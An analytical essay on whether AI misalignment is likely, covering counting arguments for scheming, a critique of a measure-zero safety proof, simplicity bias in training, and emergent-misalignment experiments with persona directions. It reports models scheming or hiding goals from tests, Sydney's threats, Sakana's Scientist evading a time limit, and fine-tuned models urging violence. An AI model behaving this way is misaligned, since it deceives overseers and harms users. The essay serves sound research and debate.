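He offers the start of such an argument. He says language models learn to reason strategically, and that a strategic system with misaligned goals will hide them because people would otherwise stop it. If that is right, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence. A strategic liar would pass an honesty test, just as the crook's rigged chess engines passed the buyer's ten games, so a pass wouldn't change the odds that the system is misaligned. This is a serious problem for testing, but it doesn't make misalignment probable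 in the first place.

Arvan also lists cases in which models misbehaved. Microsoft's Sydney chatbot threatened to kill a philosophy professor, and Sakana AI's Scientist system rewrote its own code to get around a time limit. These cases show that developers had not controlled their models. But they are poor evidence that misaligned models wait to misbehave until they have power over humanity, because both models misbehaved openly before they had any.

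### Gravity and human character

If the argument worked, it would apply to much more than AI. *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible* begins with the example of gravity. All the evidence that gravity works is consistent with theories on which it stops next year, or the year after, and so on forever. There is only one theory on which it never stops. By the same reasoning, gravity should almost certainly fail at some point, yet nobody plans for this.

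The forum post answers its own objection by arguing that it may be safe to assume simple explanations are right about nature, but learning algorithms can have complicated consequences that nobody intended, and a model's circumstances keep changing. This reply has some merit, because developers select models for how they behave under observation, and no such selection acts on gravity. But accepting it means giving up the argument from numbers. There are endless alternative explanations for both gravity and a language model's behavior, so the number of alternatives can't be what makes models more worrying. The difference is how likely a complicated rule is to arise in each case.

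Human character is a harder case for Arvan's argument. A friend who has been honest for 30 years has behaved exactly as she would have if she planned to start lying on her sixtieth birthday, or on any of countless other occasions. If the number of such possible plans made betrayal more likely than honesty, it would be foolish to trust anyone.

Arvan partly accepts the comparison in his Scientific American article. He suggests that people can get adequate behaviour from AI only the way they get it from each other, through "police, military and social practices" that reward good behaviour, deter bad behaviour and correct those who misbehave. On this view, society can make bad behaviour unattractive whatever anyone ultimately wants, so it doesn't need to know their goals.

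That is sensible advice about people, but his argument undermines it. The evidence that punishment deters people is finite, and it fits the rule "punishment deters people until next March" just as well as the rule that it always does. The same is true of the evidence that police officers will do their jobs. If finite evidence can support a forecast about deterrence, it can support a forecast about honesty, and the two have to be compared by the quality of their evidence. Deterrence also works only while the police are stronger than the people they police. In Arvan's example, the system begins to lie when it gains power over humanity, which is when deterrence would stop working.

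### Safe policies and measure zero

In a related geometric argument, the preprint *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) claims to prove that the set of safe policies has measure zero. A policy is a rule for turning inputs into outputs, and measure generalizes length, area and volume to any number of dimensions. A line drawn across a square, for example, has no area, so it has measure zero within the square. Each setting of a network with a million parameters is a point in a million-dimensional space. Yao claims that the safe settings take up no volume in that space, so a setting picked at random would have zero probability of being safe.

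The argument is correct if the target is exact. Suppose a controller with one parameter, w, opens a relief valve whenever the pressure in a boiler rises above w, and the designer wants w to be exactly 5. A w chosen at random between 0 and 10 has zero probability of being exactly 5. But if any value from 4.9 to 5.1 keeps the boiler from bursting, the safe values cover 0.2 of a range of 10, so a random choice has a 2% chance of being safe.

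Yao says the theorem covers policies that are safe by some margin, but the proof doesn't support this. The proof is roughly as follows.

1. Define a network's safety margin as the smallest distance between any input and the boundary beyond which the network acts unsafely. The network counts as safe if its margin is at least some number ε.
2. The margin changes continuously as the parameters change.
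3. From any safe setting, a tiny change to the parameters in the right direction will reduce the margin to below ε.
4. Every safe setting therefore has unsafe ones arbitrarily close to it, so the safe settings have no volume.

The claim that the margin changes continuously contradicts the claim that a tiny change is always enough to make a safe network unsafe. Suppose ε is 0.01 and a network has a margin of 0.05. Continuity guarantees that small enough changes to the parameters will move the margin by less than 0.04, so the network will stay safe. The parameter settings within reach of such changes fill a small ball with a volume above zero. Only a network whose margin is exactly 0.01 could be made unsafe by an arbitrarily small change.

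The final step would fail even if there were unsafe settings arbitrarily close to every safe one, because the unsafe ones could still make up a negligible share of all settings. Fractions, for example, occur in every stretch of the number line, however short, but their total length is zero.

The preprint's own simulation also counts against the theorem. Yao sampled 50,000 simple policies at random and found that 186 of them (0.372%) had a probability of causing harm below the chosen limit of 1%. If safe policies had measure zero in the sampled space, a random sample would almost certainly contain none.

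Having measure zero doesn't distinguish safe networks from unsafe ones on a real computer. With 16-bit parameters, the computer can store only finitely many networks, and any finite set of points in a continuous space has measure zero. The safe networks it can store therefore have measure zero, and so do the unsafe ones.

A positive volume can still be extremely small. If a system had ten parameters like the boiler's w, and each had to fall independently within a safe 2% of its range, a random setting would be safe about once in 10^17 tries. With a million parameters, random search would almost certainly fail. But the settings that make a network write grammatical English are also a tiny fraction of the total, and training routinely finds them because gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss.

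Yao argues that training paths would miss the safe settings too, because a typical curve misses any set that is thin enough. For example, a fly crossing a room at random will almost certainly not touch a thread hung in it. But a set can have measure zero without being that thin. A curtain with no thickness has no volume, yet if it divides the room, a fly can't get from one side to the other without passing through it. Yao therefore assumes, as an axiom, that the set of safe policies is thin like the thread. Training also isn't random. It moves towards settings with low loss, and it can approach them even if they have no volume. Whether it approaches the safe settings depends on whether they have low loss, which geometry alone doesn't determine.

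The preprint's second argument that safe policies are rare relies on counting. With n yes-or-no inputs there are 2^n possible situations and 2^(2^n) possible policies, each of which answers yes or no in every situation. If exactly one policy is safe, the safe share is one in 65,536 with four inputs and about 1 in 10^308 with ten. This result assumes that every situation has only one acceptable response. If instead only three of the 16 situations are dangerous, and either response is fine in the rest, one policy in eight is safe. The share is still one in eight with ten inputs if there are still only three dangerous situations.

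### What tests of behaviour leave open

Part of both arguments is correct. Yao proves that for any finite set of tests, some policy passes them all and does something catastrophic on an input that the tests left out. The proof takes a policy that passes, chooses an untested input, and changes what the policy does there. Arvan is therefore right that behavioural evidence alone can never exclude every misaligned goal while untested inputs remain. This remains true with finite precision or a better choice of probabilities.

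Tests can still establish a limit on how often a system fails. If a system passes 299 tests that resemble its real work, with no failures, a tester can be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time. Yao thinks society will demand a failure rate of one in a billion from very powerful systems, and calculates that a system making 1,000 decisions a second would still fail about every 11.6 days. Confirming that rate with the same confidence would take about three billion tests without a failure. At 1,000 tests a second, this would take about five weeks, which is feasible if someone can supply the tests and judge the results automatically. Making the tests resemble real use is harder. If a system can recognize a test, or waits until it has real power before it misbehaves, the tests don't resemble real use, and running more of the same kind won't fix that.

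Even a complete record of a system's behaviour would not be enough to predict how further training would change it. Consider two tiny networks that each multiply their input by two parameters in turn. One has parameters 1 and 1, and the other has 10 and 0.1, so both output exactly what they receive, and no test of their outputs can tell them apart. Suppose a developer then trains both on the same example to lower the output. Gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to the other one. If the step subtracts 0.05 times the other parameter, the first network ends up with 0.95 and 0.95 and multiplies its input by about 0.9. The second ends up with 9.995 and −0.4 and multiplies its input by about −4.

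The developer could have predicted this by examining the parameters. Arvan would object that observations of a network's inner workings are also finite. He dismisses Anthropic's claim to have mapped the mind of a language model by isolating millions of concepts inside it, and he is right that a list of concepts doesn't prove what the model will do with them. But a proof about the parameters would cover every input, just as a proof that a sorting algorithm is correct covers every list.

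The difficulty is finding such proofs. Yao shows that checking a policy for perfect safety is as hard as checking whether a logical formula is true for every combination of its inputs. Nobody knows a fast method that works for all formulas. Trying every combination of 100 yes-or-no inputs would take about 40 trillion years at a billion combinations a second. The obstacle is time, whereas undecidability would rule out a general method however long it ran. The result also applies to the worst case, and many formulas are easy to check. Yao replies that the worst case is the right one to consider, because a capable misaligned system would look for inputs on which its safeguards fail. That is a good reason to want a proof that covers every input, but developers could still try to build systems for which such a proof is easy to find.

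Programmers have done this for some ordinary software. A commenter on *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible* gives the example of Rust, a programming language whose "borrow checker" examines a program before it runs and rejects it if it might misuse memory in certain ways. Programmers used to test for these errors and could never be sure they had found them all. Rust's checker rules them out by restricting how people write programs. Programmers recognized the need for something like it in the 1970s, a 1987 paper inspired the research behind it, and Rust became a realistic choice for most projects only in the past decade or so. The commenter expects a comparable method for superhuman AI to be much harder to develop, because its inventors would first have to define precisely what a misaligned goal is, which is far less clear than what counts as misusing memory.

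## Which goals training makes likely

More than one rule can fit a network's training data. Until people can prove what the network will do on every input, they have to estimate which of these rules it has probably learned. Which rule it learns depends on the inductive bias of training, which seems to favour simple rules. One likely reason is that a network can compute a simple rule in many more ways than a complicated one.

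### Why training favours simple rules

A simple artificial neuron takes two inputs, each of which is 0 or 1. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to a third number, and outputs yes if the total is above zero. If the weights and the third number can each be −1, 0 or 1, the neuron has 27 possible settings. Twelve of them give no for every pair of inputs, and four give yes for every pair. The other 11 each compute a different rule, such as "yes only if both inputs are 1".

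Suppose the training examples require the neuron to answer no to (0, 0) and (1, 0). Four rules fit, one for each way of answering the other two inputs. If those rules were equally likely, the neuron would have a 25% chance of learning "always no". But 15 settings fit the examples, and 12 of them make the neuron always answer no, so a fitting setting picked at random has an 80% chance of producing that rule.

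Something similar may happen in large networks. A simple rule leaves many parameters free to vary, so the settings that compute it fill a broad region, which gradient descent is more likely to reach than a narrow one. This is only an approximation, because gradient descent doesn't choose settings at random.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope collect evidence that training has some such bias. In one experiment, Caballero and colleagues trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible four-digit addition problems. The number of rules that fit all 992 has about 430 million digits, and almost all of those rules get most other problems wrong. Yet the network learned to solve problems it had not seen.

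Networks can represent the bad rules, as Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed by deliberately training classifiers to do badly on new data. They were almost perfect on their training examples but less than 53% accurate on new ones, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5% accuracy on new examples, even though bad settings lay close to the ones it found.

The bias doesn't seem to disappear in larger networks. Larger networks can represent more bad rules, but Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually generalize better than narrow ones. In 2018, Draxler and colleagues found that they could move gradually between the parameters of separately trained networks while keeping the loss low, which suggests that the outcome of training is less arbitrary than it might be. But these results are about performance on ordinary tasks, so we can't infer from them which goals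 are simple for a large language model.

A preference for simplicity can also go too far. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) warns that it could lead a model to a simplistic and dangerous version of human values. The paper draws on singular learning theory, which studies models in which many parameter settings do the same thing. For an idealized Bayesian learner, the theory gives each kind of solution a score of roughly

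nL + λ log n,

where n is the number of examples, L is the average loss and λ measures complexity. The learner favours the lowest score. Suppose a simple solution has a loss 0.001 higher than an accurate one, and a λ that is 10 lower. After 1,000 examples, the extra loss costs it 1 point and its simplicity saves it 69, so the learner prefers it. After a million examples, the extra loss costs 1,000 points and the simplicity saves only 138. The accurate solution takes the lead at about 117,000 examples.

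Human values contain many exceptions that rarely come up, and a model that ignores one of them may lose very little accuracy. Developers can give the model more examples of the exception, but they have to think of the exception first.

### An example with 16 inputs

Suppose a system has to answer yes or no to 16 possible inputs, and it has answered 12 of them correctly. It could answer the other four in 16 ways, so 16 rules fit the results, and only one is the intended rule.

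- If all 16 rules are equally likely, the intended one has a probability of about 6%.
- If a rule's weight halves with each extra bit of description, and every rival needs 8 more bits than the intended rule, the intended rule has a probability of 1 / (1 + 15/256), or about 94%.
- If one of those rivals is instead 2 bits shorter than the intended rule, it gets four times the intended rule's weight. The probability of the intended rule falls to about 20%.

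There are 15 rival rules in every case. Simplicity makes the intended rule very likely in the second case but unlikely in the third, because the third contains a simpler, unintended rule. Testing a thirteenth input on which that simpler rule gives the wrong answer could fix this. If the system answers correctly, the intended rule's probability rises to about 97%.

Langosco and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right whether or not the coin was there. When they moved the coin in just a couple of percent of the training episodes, the agent learned to go for the coin instead. Countless strange rules would still have fitted the new training data, but the agent didn't learn any of them.

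It is hard to predict which rule will be simple for a network to learn. In *AI Goals Forecast*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2025) calls such prediction "more an art than a science". He describes a small network that learned to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top right. When experimenters put it elsewhere, the network went past it to the top-right corner. Its rule was roughly "go to the top right, and once there, get the cheese". This rule is longer in English than "get the cheese", so a rule's length in English is a poor guide to how easily a network will learn it.

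### The counting argument for scheming

A scheming AI behaves well in training because this will help it gain power later. Its goal extends beyond the episode, roughly the period over which training rewards the results of its actions. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) sets out an argument that training would tend to produce such systems.

1. A model that wants what the developers reward has to want gold coins within the episode.
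2. A model that has learned a slightly different goal, and isn't trying to do well in training for its own purposes, has to want something that closely tracks the coins, such as round gold objects.
3. A model that wants reward for its own sake has to want reward within the episode.
4. A schemer could want almost anything in the long run, because collecting coins now would help it survive training and pursue its goal afterwards.
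5. There are therefore more schemers that do well in training than other models that do, so other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith doesn't accept the last step as it stands, because it treats training as equally likely to select each model. He compares this to guessing where Bob went for dinner. Even if a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Chinese food may not be the best guess, because Bob might prefer Mexican.

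He also shows how quickly training could select a goal that doesn't lead to scheming, even if scheming goals vastly outnumber the others. Suppose there are 2^100 scheming goals for every other goal, and each step of gradient descent can halve the set of goals that remain. A hundred extra steps would then be enough, and training a very large model may involve more than a million. The ratio is made up, and nobody knows whether training would use those steps that way.

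Carlsmith is more persuaded by a "hazy" version of the argument, in which so many goals could lead to scheming that the possibility deserves serious weight until someone explains why training won't select for it. He puts the probability of scheming at roughly 25% if developers use standard methods to train goal-directed AIs sophisticated enough to scheme.

He also considers how training might lead to scheming. A model could acquire a long-term goal because goals have no time limits by default, and begin scheming once it understood its situation. But training would penalize that goal whenever it led the model to give up reward now for a later benefit. Alternatively, training might give a model a long-term goal because scheming would raise its reward. This would be hard because gradient descent makes tiny changes, and a model that is slightly closer to scheming may not score any better.

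The number of possible scheming goals also creates a problem for the schemer. If almost any long-term goal would produce the same good behaviour in training, then training does not favour the schemer's particular goal over the others. That goal could drift even while the model behaved well, and then scheming would not have protected it. This matters less if the schemer's original goal would still be served by later AIs with somewhat different goals taking power.

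### Does the argument prove too much?

Belrose and Pope answer the counting argument by applying its reasoning to overfitting, in which a network learns a rule that matches the training examples but fails on new ones. Far more rules overfit than generalize, so the same reasoning would predict that networks almost always overfit. The addition experiment is one of many that contradict this prediction.

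They argue that both arguments misuse the principle of indifference, which says to give every outcome the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities it gives depend on how the outcomes are divided up. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, in which an equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners on the edge, and someone draws a random chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle. The chance that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on which method is used to pick the chord at random.

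- If someone picks the two endpoints at random, the chance is 1/3.
- If they pick a random radius, and then a random point on it for the chord to cross at right angles, the chance is 1/2.
- If they pick the chord's midpoint at random from inside the circle, the chance is 1/4.

The share of possible AIs that are schemers depends on whether we count goals, behaviours or parameter settings. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

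Several people replied that the parody counts the wrong things. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, for example, has said that the counting arguments he likes concern parameter settings, not the rules those settings compute. One reply under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* compares a network to a one-megabyte file. If a table of memorized answers fills half the file, the other half could contain anything, which gives about 2^4,000,000 possible files. A short program that solves the problem might fill only a thousandth of the file, which gives about 2^7,992,000. Counting files therefore predicts that the network will generalize, just as counting the neuron's settings predicted "always no".

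This is a good answer to the parody, but it changes the argument. If settings are what matter, a large number of scheming goals is no longer enough. Defenders have to show that those goals also account for many of the settings that do well in training.

Another commenter under Belrose and Pope's post tries to show this by comparing description lengths. "The goal is helpfulness" is longer than "the goal is". If the second description leaves the goal to chance, almost any goal could complete it, and a capable schemer would do equally well in training with most of them. Having many possible goals and having a short description are then the same advantage described in two ways.

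The size of the advantage depends on what else a schemer needs. Suppose the intended goal takes 30 bits to specify, and a schemer can have any goal that fits in 30 bits. That allows about a billion schemers for each intended model. If a schemer also needs 40 bits of extra machinery to plan and maintain its deception, schemers in total are still about 1,000 times less likely than the intended model. If it needs only 20 extra bits, they are about 1,000 times more likely. These numbers are invented, and they assume that nearly every goal would motivate scheming.

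The commenter argues that a powerful AI would already have most of this machinery, since we are assuming it can plan far ahead and understand people. That seems right about the ability to deceive, but a model may also need something that makes it use that ability. Deception also takes ongoing work, because the model has to keep track of both the truth and its story. Carlsmith thinks training may favour models that avoid this extra work, and calls this a key source of hope.

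The intended goal might also take far fewer than 30 bits to specify. If a model has already learned the concept of helpfulness from human writing, training may only need to connect that concept to its choices. But the model has learned many other concepts the same way, so this makes the goals people talk about more likely, including the bad ones.

Belrose and Pope also object that the argument treats a goal as a separate part that training can swap while leaving the rest of the model alone. They think a goal is usually only a convenient description of a pattern of behaviour, as it would be in a chess network with no separate evaluation to reverse. Their objection weakens the argument when it is applied to models that mostly follow learned habits. But a person who books a flight to New York because she has business there has a goal that explains and predicts what she does, and an AI that planned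 its actions the same way would too.

They also write that deep learning must strongly favour the kind of generalization people want, or it would not be economically useful. One reply is that training has no access to what people want. When a model generalizes badly, engineers guess what was missing from the data, add it and try again. The finished product works partly because people corrected the failures they noticed. That process is less reliable for scheming, because a successful schemer would show no failure for engineers to correct.

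In the discussion under *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a defender of counting says that friendly goals make up a tiny share of the possibilities under almost any way of dividing them up, unless someone builds in a lot of specific information. The post's author replies that, of all the genomes that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps only a tiny fraction would produce one with legs. Yet legs are common among intelligent animals because evolution selects for them. Training can also find rare parameter settings, such as those that produce grammatical English, but the example doesn't show that training selects for friendliness as evolution selected for legs.

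### Many shapes that fit the same data

People who warn about AI sometimes draw the training data as a teal shape and the possible AIs as black shapes, many of which fit the teal one equally well. In an online exchange, a critic said this picture ignores how complicated each black shape is. If training favours simple functions, it has almost no chance of producing most of the complicated ones, however many there are.

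The critic agreed that the simplest function might be misaligned and wasn't claiming that AI is safe, but argued that people would then have to explain why the data favour a bad function. The number of shapes doesn't explain that. The critic also asked how today's assistants could work at all if training were as unpredictable as the picture suggests. These assistants follow kinds of instruction that they never saw in training, and even follow instructions in other languages when the training examples were in English.

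Defenders of the picture accepted that the bias is real but doubted that it is strong enough to remove the problem. They argued that nobody knows how to choose data that would lead an AI to value human flourishing above all else. The simplest function that fits the data might therefore look strange to people, because it reflects regularities they had not noticed. Image classifiers already rely on patterns in pictures that people can't see.

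The critic replied that such patterns support a different worry. If a classifier learns a real regularity in its data, training is working predictably, and developers have misunderstood what they are training for. They need to study their data and rewards. If the outcome were chaotic, repeating the same training could give a completely different goal each time, so developers could not rely on one run to predict the next.

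The two sides disagreed less than their argument suggested. Both thought that superintelligence could be extremely dangerous, and neither claimed to know which function would count as simplest in training. The critic is right that the picture is a poor explanation without simplicity. In the 16-input example, the defenders fear the case where one rival is 2 bits shorter.

They disagreed more about what people can learn from looking at the data. The critic thought today's language models are fairly safe because they mostly produce variations on internet text, which is itself fairly safe. This becomes less reassuring as models learn more from rewards and from text written by other AIs, because people can't read all of that text and a badly chosen reward will strengthen the wrong behaviour. A defender pointed out that most companies' plans for superintelligence seem to rely on that kind of data.

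### Lists of candidate goals

Arvan treats the range of possible misaligned goals as endless, but forecasters usually work with a short list. Kokotajlo's list is part of AI 2027, a scenario about the near future of AI, and concerns an imagined system called Agent-3. Agent-3 can do the work of a research engineer and has learned from video games, programming problems and records of real work. Kokotajlo and two colleagues each estimated how likely various kinds of goal were to feature prominently in its behaviour.

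| Kind of goal | Example | Range of the three estimates |
|---|---|---|
| The written specification | Following the company's rules even when breaking them would earn more reward | 5–40% |
| What the developers intended | Doing what they meant when the rules say something else | 15–40% |
| An unintended version of either | Being "honest" in a way that allows misleading statements | 40–70% |
| Reward | Doing whatever would score well | 5–50% |
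| Proxies and instrumental goals | Gathering resources, or raising any score it sees | 50–80% |
| Other | Acting like an AI from science fiction | 50–90% |

The estimates add up to more than 100% because a system could have several of these goals. It might weigh them against each other, like someone who gives a tenth of her income to charity. Or it might switch between them, like a man who thinks only about his career until he sees a child drowning. All three forecasters gave switching a probability of at least 80%.

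The reasons behind the estimates conflict. A model that cares about anything other than reward will sometimes miss a chance to score higher, and training will then push it towards caring about reward. But most people don't devote their lives to stimulating their brains' reward systems, even though those systems shaped what they want. The results of some experiments, including the one with the cheese, are consistent with models learning proxies. But the written specification is a good guide to what training rewards, so it's not obvious why a model would learn a proxy that is a worse guide.

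A short list is compatible with an unlimited range of possible goals, because each entry covers many goals. "Proxies" alone could include wanting high scores, more computer memory, or praise from a particular supervisor. The list groups goals by how they might arise, which helps in deciding what to change in training. It helps less in predicting what a system would do with power, since two proxies could lead to very different behaviour.

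The forecasters gave "Other" the highest range among the six kinds of goal, and one gave it 90%, which suggests that the named entries are not enough. "Other" includes ideas absorbed from fiction, conclusions the system reaches by thinking about morality, and anything else the list leaves out. Kokotajlo notes that it is hard to tell a plausible story about how most specific goals in this category would arise. That makes each of them a poor forecast, but people's failure to think of a story is only weak evidence that training can't produce the goal.

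Someone could also secretly train a goal into a system. An employee could train it to serve him instead of the company, or an outsider could plant examples in its training data. Such a goal might be very unlikely to arise by accident but still be likely in a system that someone who wanted it to have that goal could access.

The list also describes a single system, while the scenario involves 200,000 copies of Agent-3 working together. Each copy might follow the specification fairly well, but the group could pursue something that none of them would choose alone. For example, if the copies approve one another's requests for small exceptions, these could add up to a policy that no copy would have approved.

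Goals that people have no words for are perhaps the hardest to add to the list. Every goal on it depends on concepts that its writers already had, such as reward, honesty and resources. If capable minds mostly use the same concepts as people, the list could cover most of the likely goals. But a network might learn a proxy based on a pattern that people can't see, as image classifiers do, and no forecaster would have thought to include it.

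## How varied misalignment is in trained models

Researchers can study misalignment by deliberately making models misbehave and comparing the results. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples, in this case 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security holes. Afterwards the model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash, and called for the eradication of humanity. This is emergent misalignment, broad bad behaviour that appears after training on one narrow kind of bad example. According to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, experts surveyed before the result was published found it highly unexpected.

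Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the experimenters saw misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had selected, but only 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Two controls suggest that the apparent intention behind the code mattered. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that neither training on secure code nor training on insecure code presented as educational material caused this misalignment.

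The second control gave a less clear result in a smaller model. When Nadaf fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time after insecure code and 4.5–8.0% after the educational version. The effect of the first training step did fit the original finding, since insecure code raised the model's preference for misaligned answers slightly more than educational code did. But a first step on ordinary, harmless chat raised it even more, so intention is probably not the only thing in the data that matters.

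### One direction for many kinds of bad advice

Many other kinds of data have a similar effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, had GPT-4o write thousands of questions, with correct and incorrect answers, in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Fine-tuning a model on the incorrect answers in any area made it broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning on the correct ones did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice gave suggestions including robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

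If such different lessons lead to similar behaviour, they may be changing the same thing inside the model. In 2025, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues looked for a common change, using a method that Wang and colleagues summarize.

1. Take a model that has become misaligned, and collect both misaligned and aligned answers.
2. Record the model's representation of each answer.
3. Average the representations of the misaligned answers, and separately those of the aligned ones.
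4. Subtract the second average from the first.

The result is a direction, a list of numbers that describes how the representations of the two kinds of answer differ on average. Suppose each representation had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 2) for misaligned answers and (1, 2) for aligned ones. The difference would be (4, 0), which lies entirely along the first axis. Removing that direction from a representation of (3, 7) would leave (0, 7). In general, if h is the representation and v is the direction scaled to length 1, removal replaces h with h − (h · v)v.

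Adding the direction to an aligned model made it misaligned, and removing the direction from many different misaligned models made them more aligned. Directions from models trained on different data were very similar, mostly scoring above 0.8, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) got a comparable effect on a model trained on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own direction cut its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%.

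There is also some evidence about which parts of a network cause misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares three separately misaligned versions of a small Qwen model and ranks their attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, by how much they contribute to the misalignment. Three of the five highest-ranked heads were the same in every version, and their activity in one version could partly replace their activity in another.

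A shared change would make sense if the broad lesson is easier to learn than the narrow one. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* cites a study in which a generally misaligned solution consistently reached a lower loss than a narrow one, even though the training data were narrow. One likely reason is the bias towards simple rules. Giving bad advice about everything is a simpler rule than giving it only about medicine, which also requires the model to learn which questions are medical.

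### Characters from human writing

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI give a more specific account of what the different lessons change. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each representation down into a few features from a searchable set of 2.1 million.

They measured how active each feature was before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. Then they tested each one by steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's representations while it writes. For ten of the features, adding the feature made the original model misaligned and subtracting it made misaligned models behave better. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds in ordinary web text to quotations from morally questionable characters. Its activity separated every misaligned model in their comparison from every aligned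 one. Several of the others respond to sarcasm, including long passages of joke advice.

Their explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many characters from human writing, some of them bad. A reckless or malicious character would give bad medical advice, so training on such advice strengthens that character and brings out the rest of its behaviour. After training that rewarded insecure code, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona in the thinking it writes out before answering.

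In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced similar features in four openly available models to a collection of a million web documents. The best-matching documents contained recurring stories about villains and domination. Steering with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in models that had been aligned.

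Nadaf tested whether the characters exist in the model before fine-tuning. The Qwen model, not yet fine-tuned, processed the same response twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the response was identical, any difference in the representations came from the description of the speaker. The differences in four unrelated subject areas overlapped by 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.0008 for random directions.

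Nadaf then blocked these directions throughout fine-tuning, and the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Blocking the same number of random directions changed nothing, and adding the directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This is good evidence, though from only one model, that fine-tuning draws on something the model already has. But the blocked model did not learn the narrow bad behaviour either, so we can't tell whether blocking stopped that behaviour from generalising or only stopped the model from learning it.

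Even if every misaligned model is playing a bad character, the characters may want different things. A tyrant and a con artist would both give misaligned answers, and averaging those answers would produce a direction that reflects what they have in common and hides their differences. When Soligo and colleagues applied their method to specific kinds of misalignment, they found a separate direction for each. A shared direction is therefore much weaker evidence that models share a goal than that they go wrong in a similar way.

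### Different data, different misbehaviour

The shared direction also seems to depend on the format of the training data. Li and colleagues compared directions from models trained on different kinds of data. The directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those for bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04, which is almost no relation. When they removed the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice, its rate of misaligned answers rose from 4.48% to 15.28%. This was one test on one model, but the result is hard to reconcile with a single direction controlling all misalignment.

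To separate format from content, researchers rewrote the dangerous medical advice as programming exercises and the insecure code as advice about programming. Such changes of format cut the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%. The direction for the original medical advice had a similarity of 0.80 to the direction for unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, but only 0.46 to the direction for the same advice rewritten as code. The direction for medical advice therefore can't be a pure measure of malice.

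Li and colleagues also found that misalignment did not spread evenly across test questions. They measured how far each of 822 questions was from the average training example in the original model's representations. Fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to questions nearer the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. When models were instead prompted to act evil, the average correlation was close to zero, although it varied a lot between models. If fine-tuning simply switched on a general evil character, the two patterns would probably be more alike.

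This doesn't rule out the account based on characters. Nadaf's blocking experiment shows that directions associated with recklessness can matter a great deal, and a model might play a bad character mainly when a question resembles those in its training. But the same fine-tuned model could then look aligned or misaligned depending on which questions a tester asked.

The kind of misbehaviour also varies with the training data. In Wang and colleagues' tests, models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention wanting control or to violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful recommendations. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd or satirical answers than those trained on subtly wrong advice.

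The largest comparison so far comes from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour in all 104 results, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hostility to humans. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. If a behaviour's rate was r before fine-tuning and r′ afterwards, its score was

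(r′ − r) / (1 − r),

the share of the possible increase that actually happened. A rise in deception from 60% to 76% and a rise in discrimination from 5% to 43% would both score 0.4, so equal scores can stand for very different changes.

They also gave each model Betley's eight questions. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Deception was the most common source of these large differences. On average, training on insecure code raised the discrimination score by 0.18 but left the rate on the eight questions at zero, so someone who relied on these usual questions would have missed the change.

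But the same results also suggest a common factor, because a model's rate of misaligned answers on the eight questions explained about 60% of the variation in the models' profiles. So the models differ a great deal in how badly they misbehave, and somewhat less in how they do it. Both figures are uncertain because Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, and because some models also lost general ability, which can look like misalignment when a question has a right answer.

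The researchers chose the eight categories, so these can't show how many kinds of misalignment are possible. Other experiments suggest there may be more variety. Domingues and colleagues cite later work by Betley's group in which individually harmless facts that together implied a particular persona also caused emergent misalignment. If a few facts can make a model adopt a character, the number of characters it could adopt might be close to the number it has read about, which is large but much smaller than the number of rules that fit a set of tests.

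A model can also become misaligned by losing good traits. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* found that strengthening several features that had become less active after fine-tuning made misaligned models behave better. But many of the most effective features had only a limited ability to make the original model misaligned when weakened. Losing a good character may therefore contribute to misalignment without being enough to cause it. The loss of safety training can't be the whole explanation either, because Wang and colleagues got about as much misalignment from fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training as from one that had.

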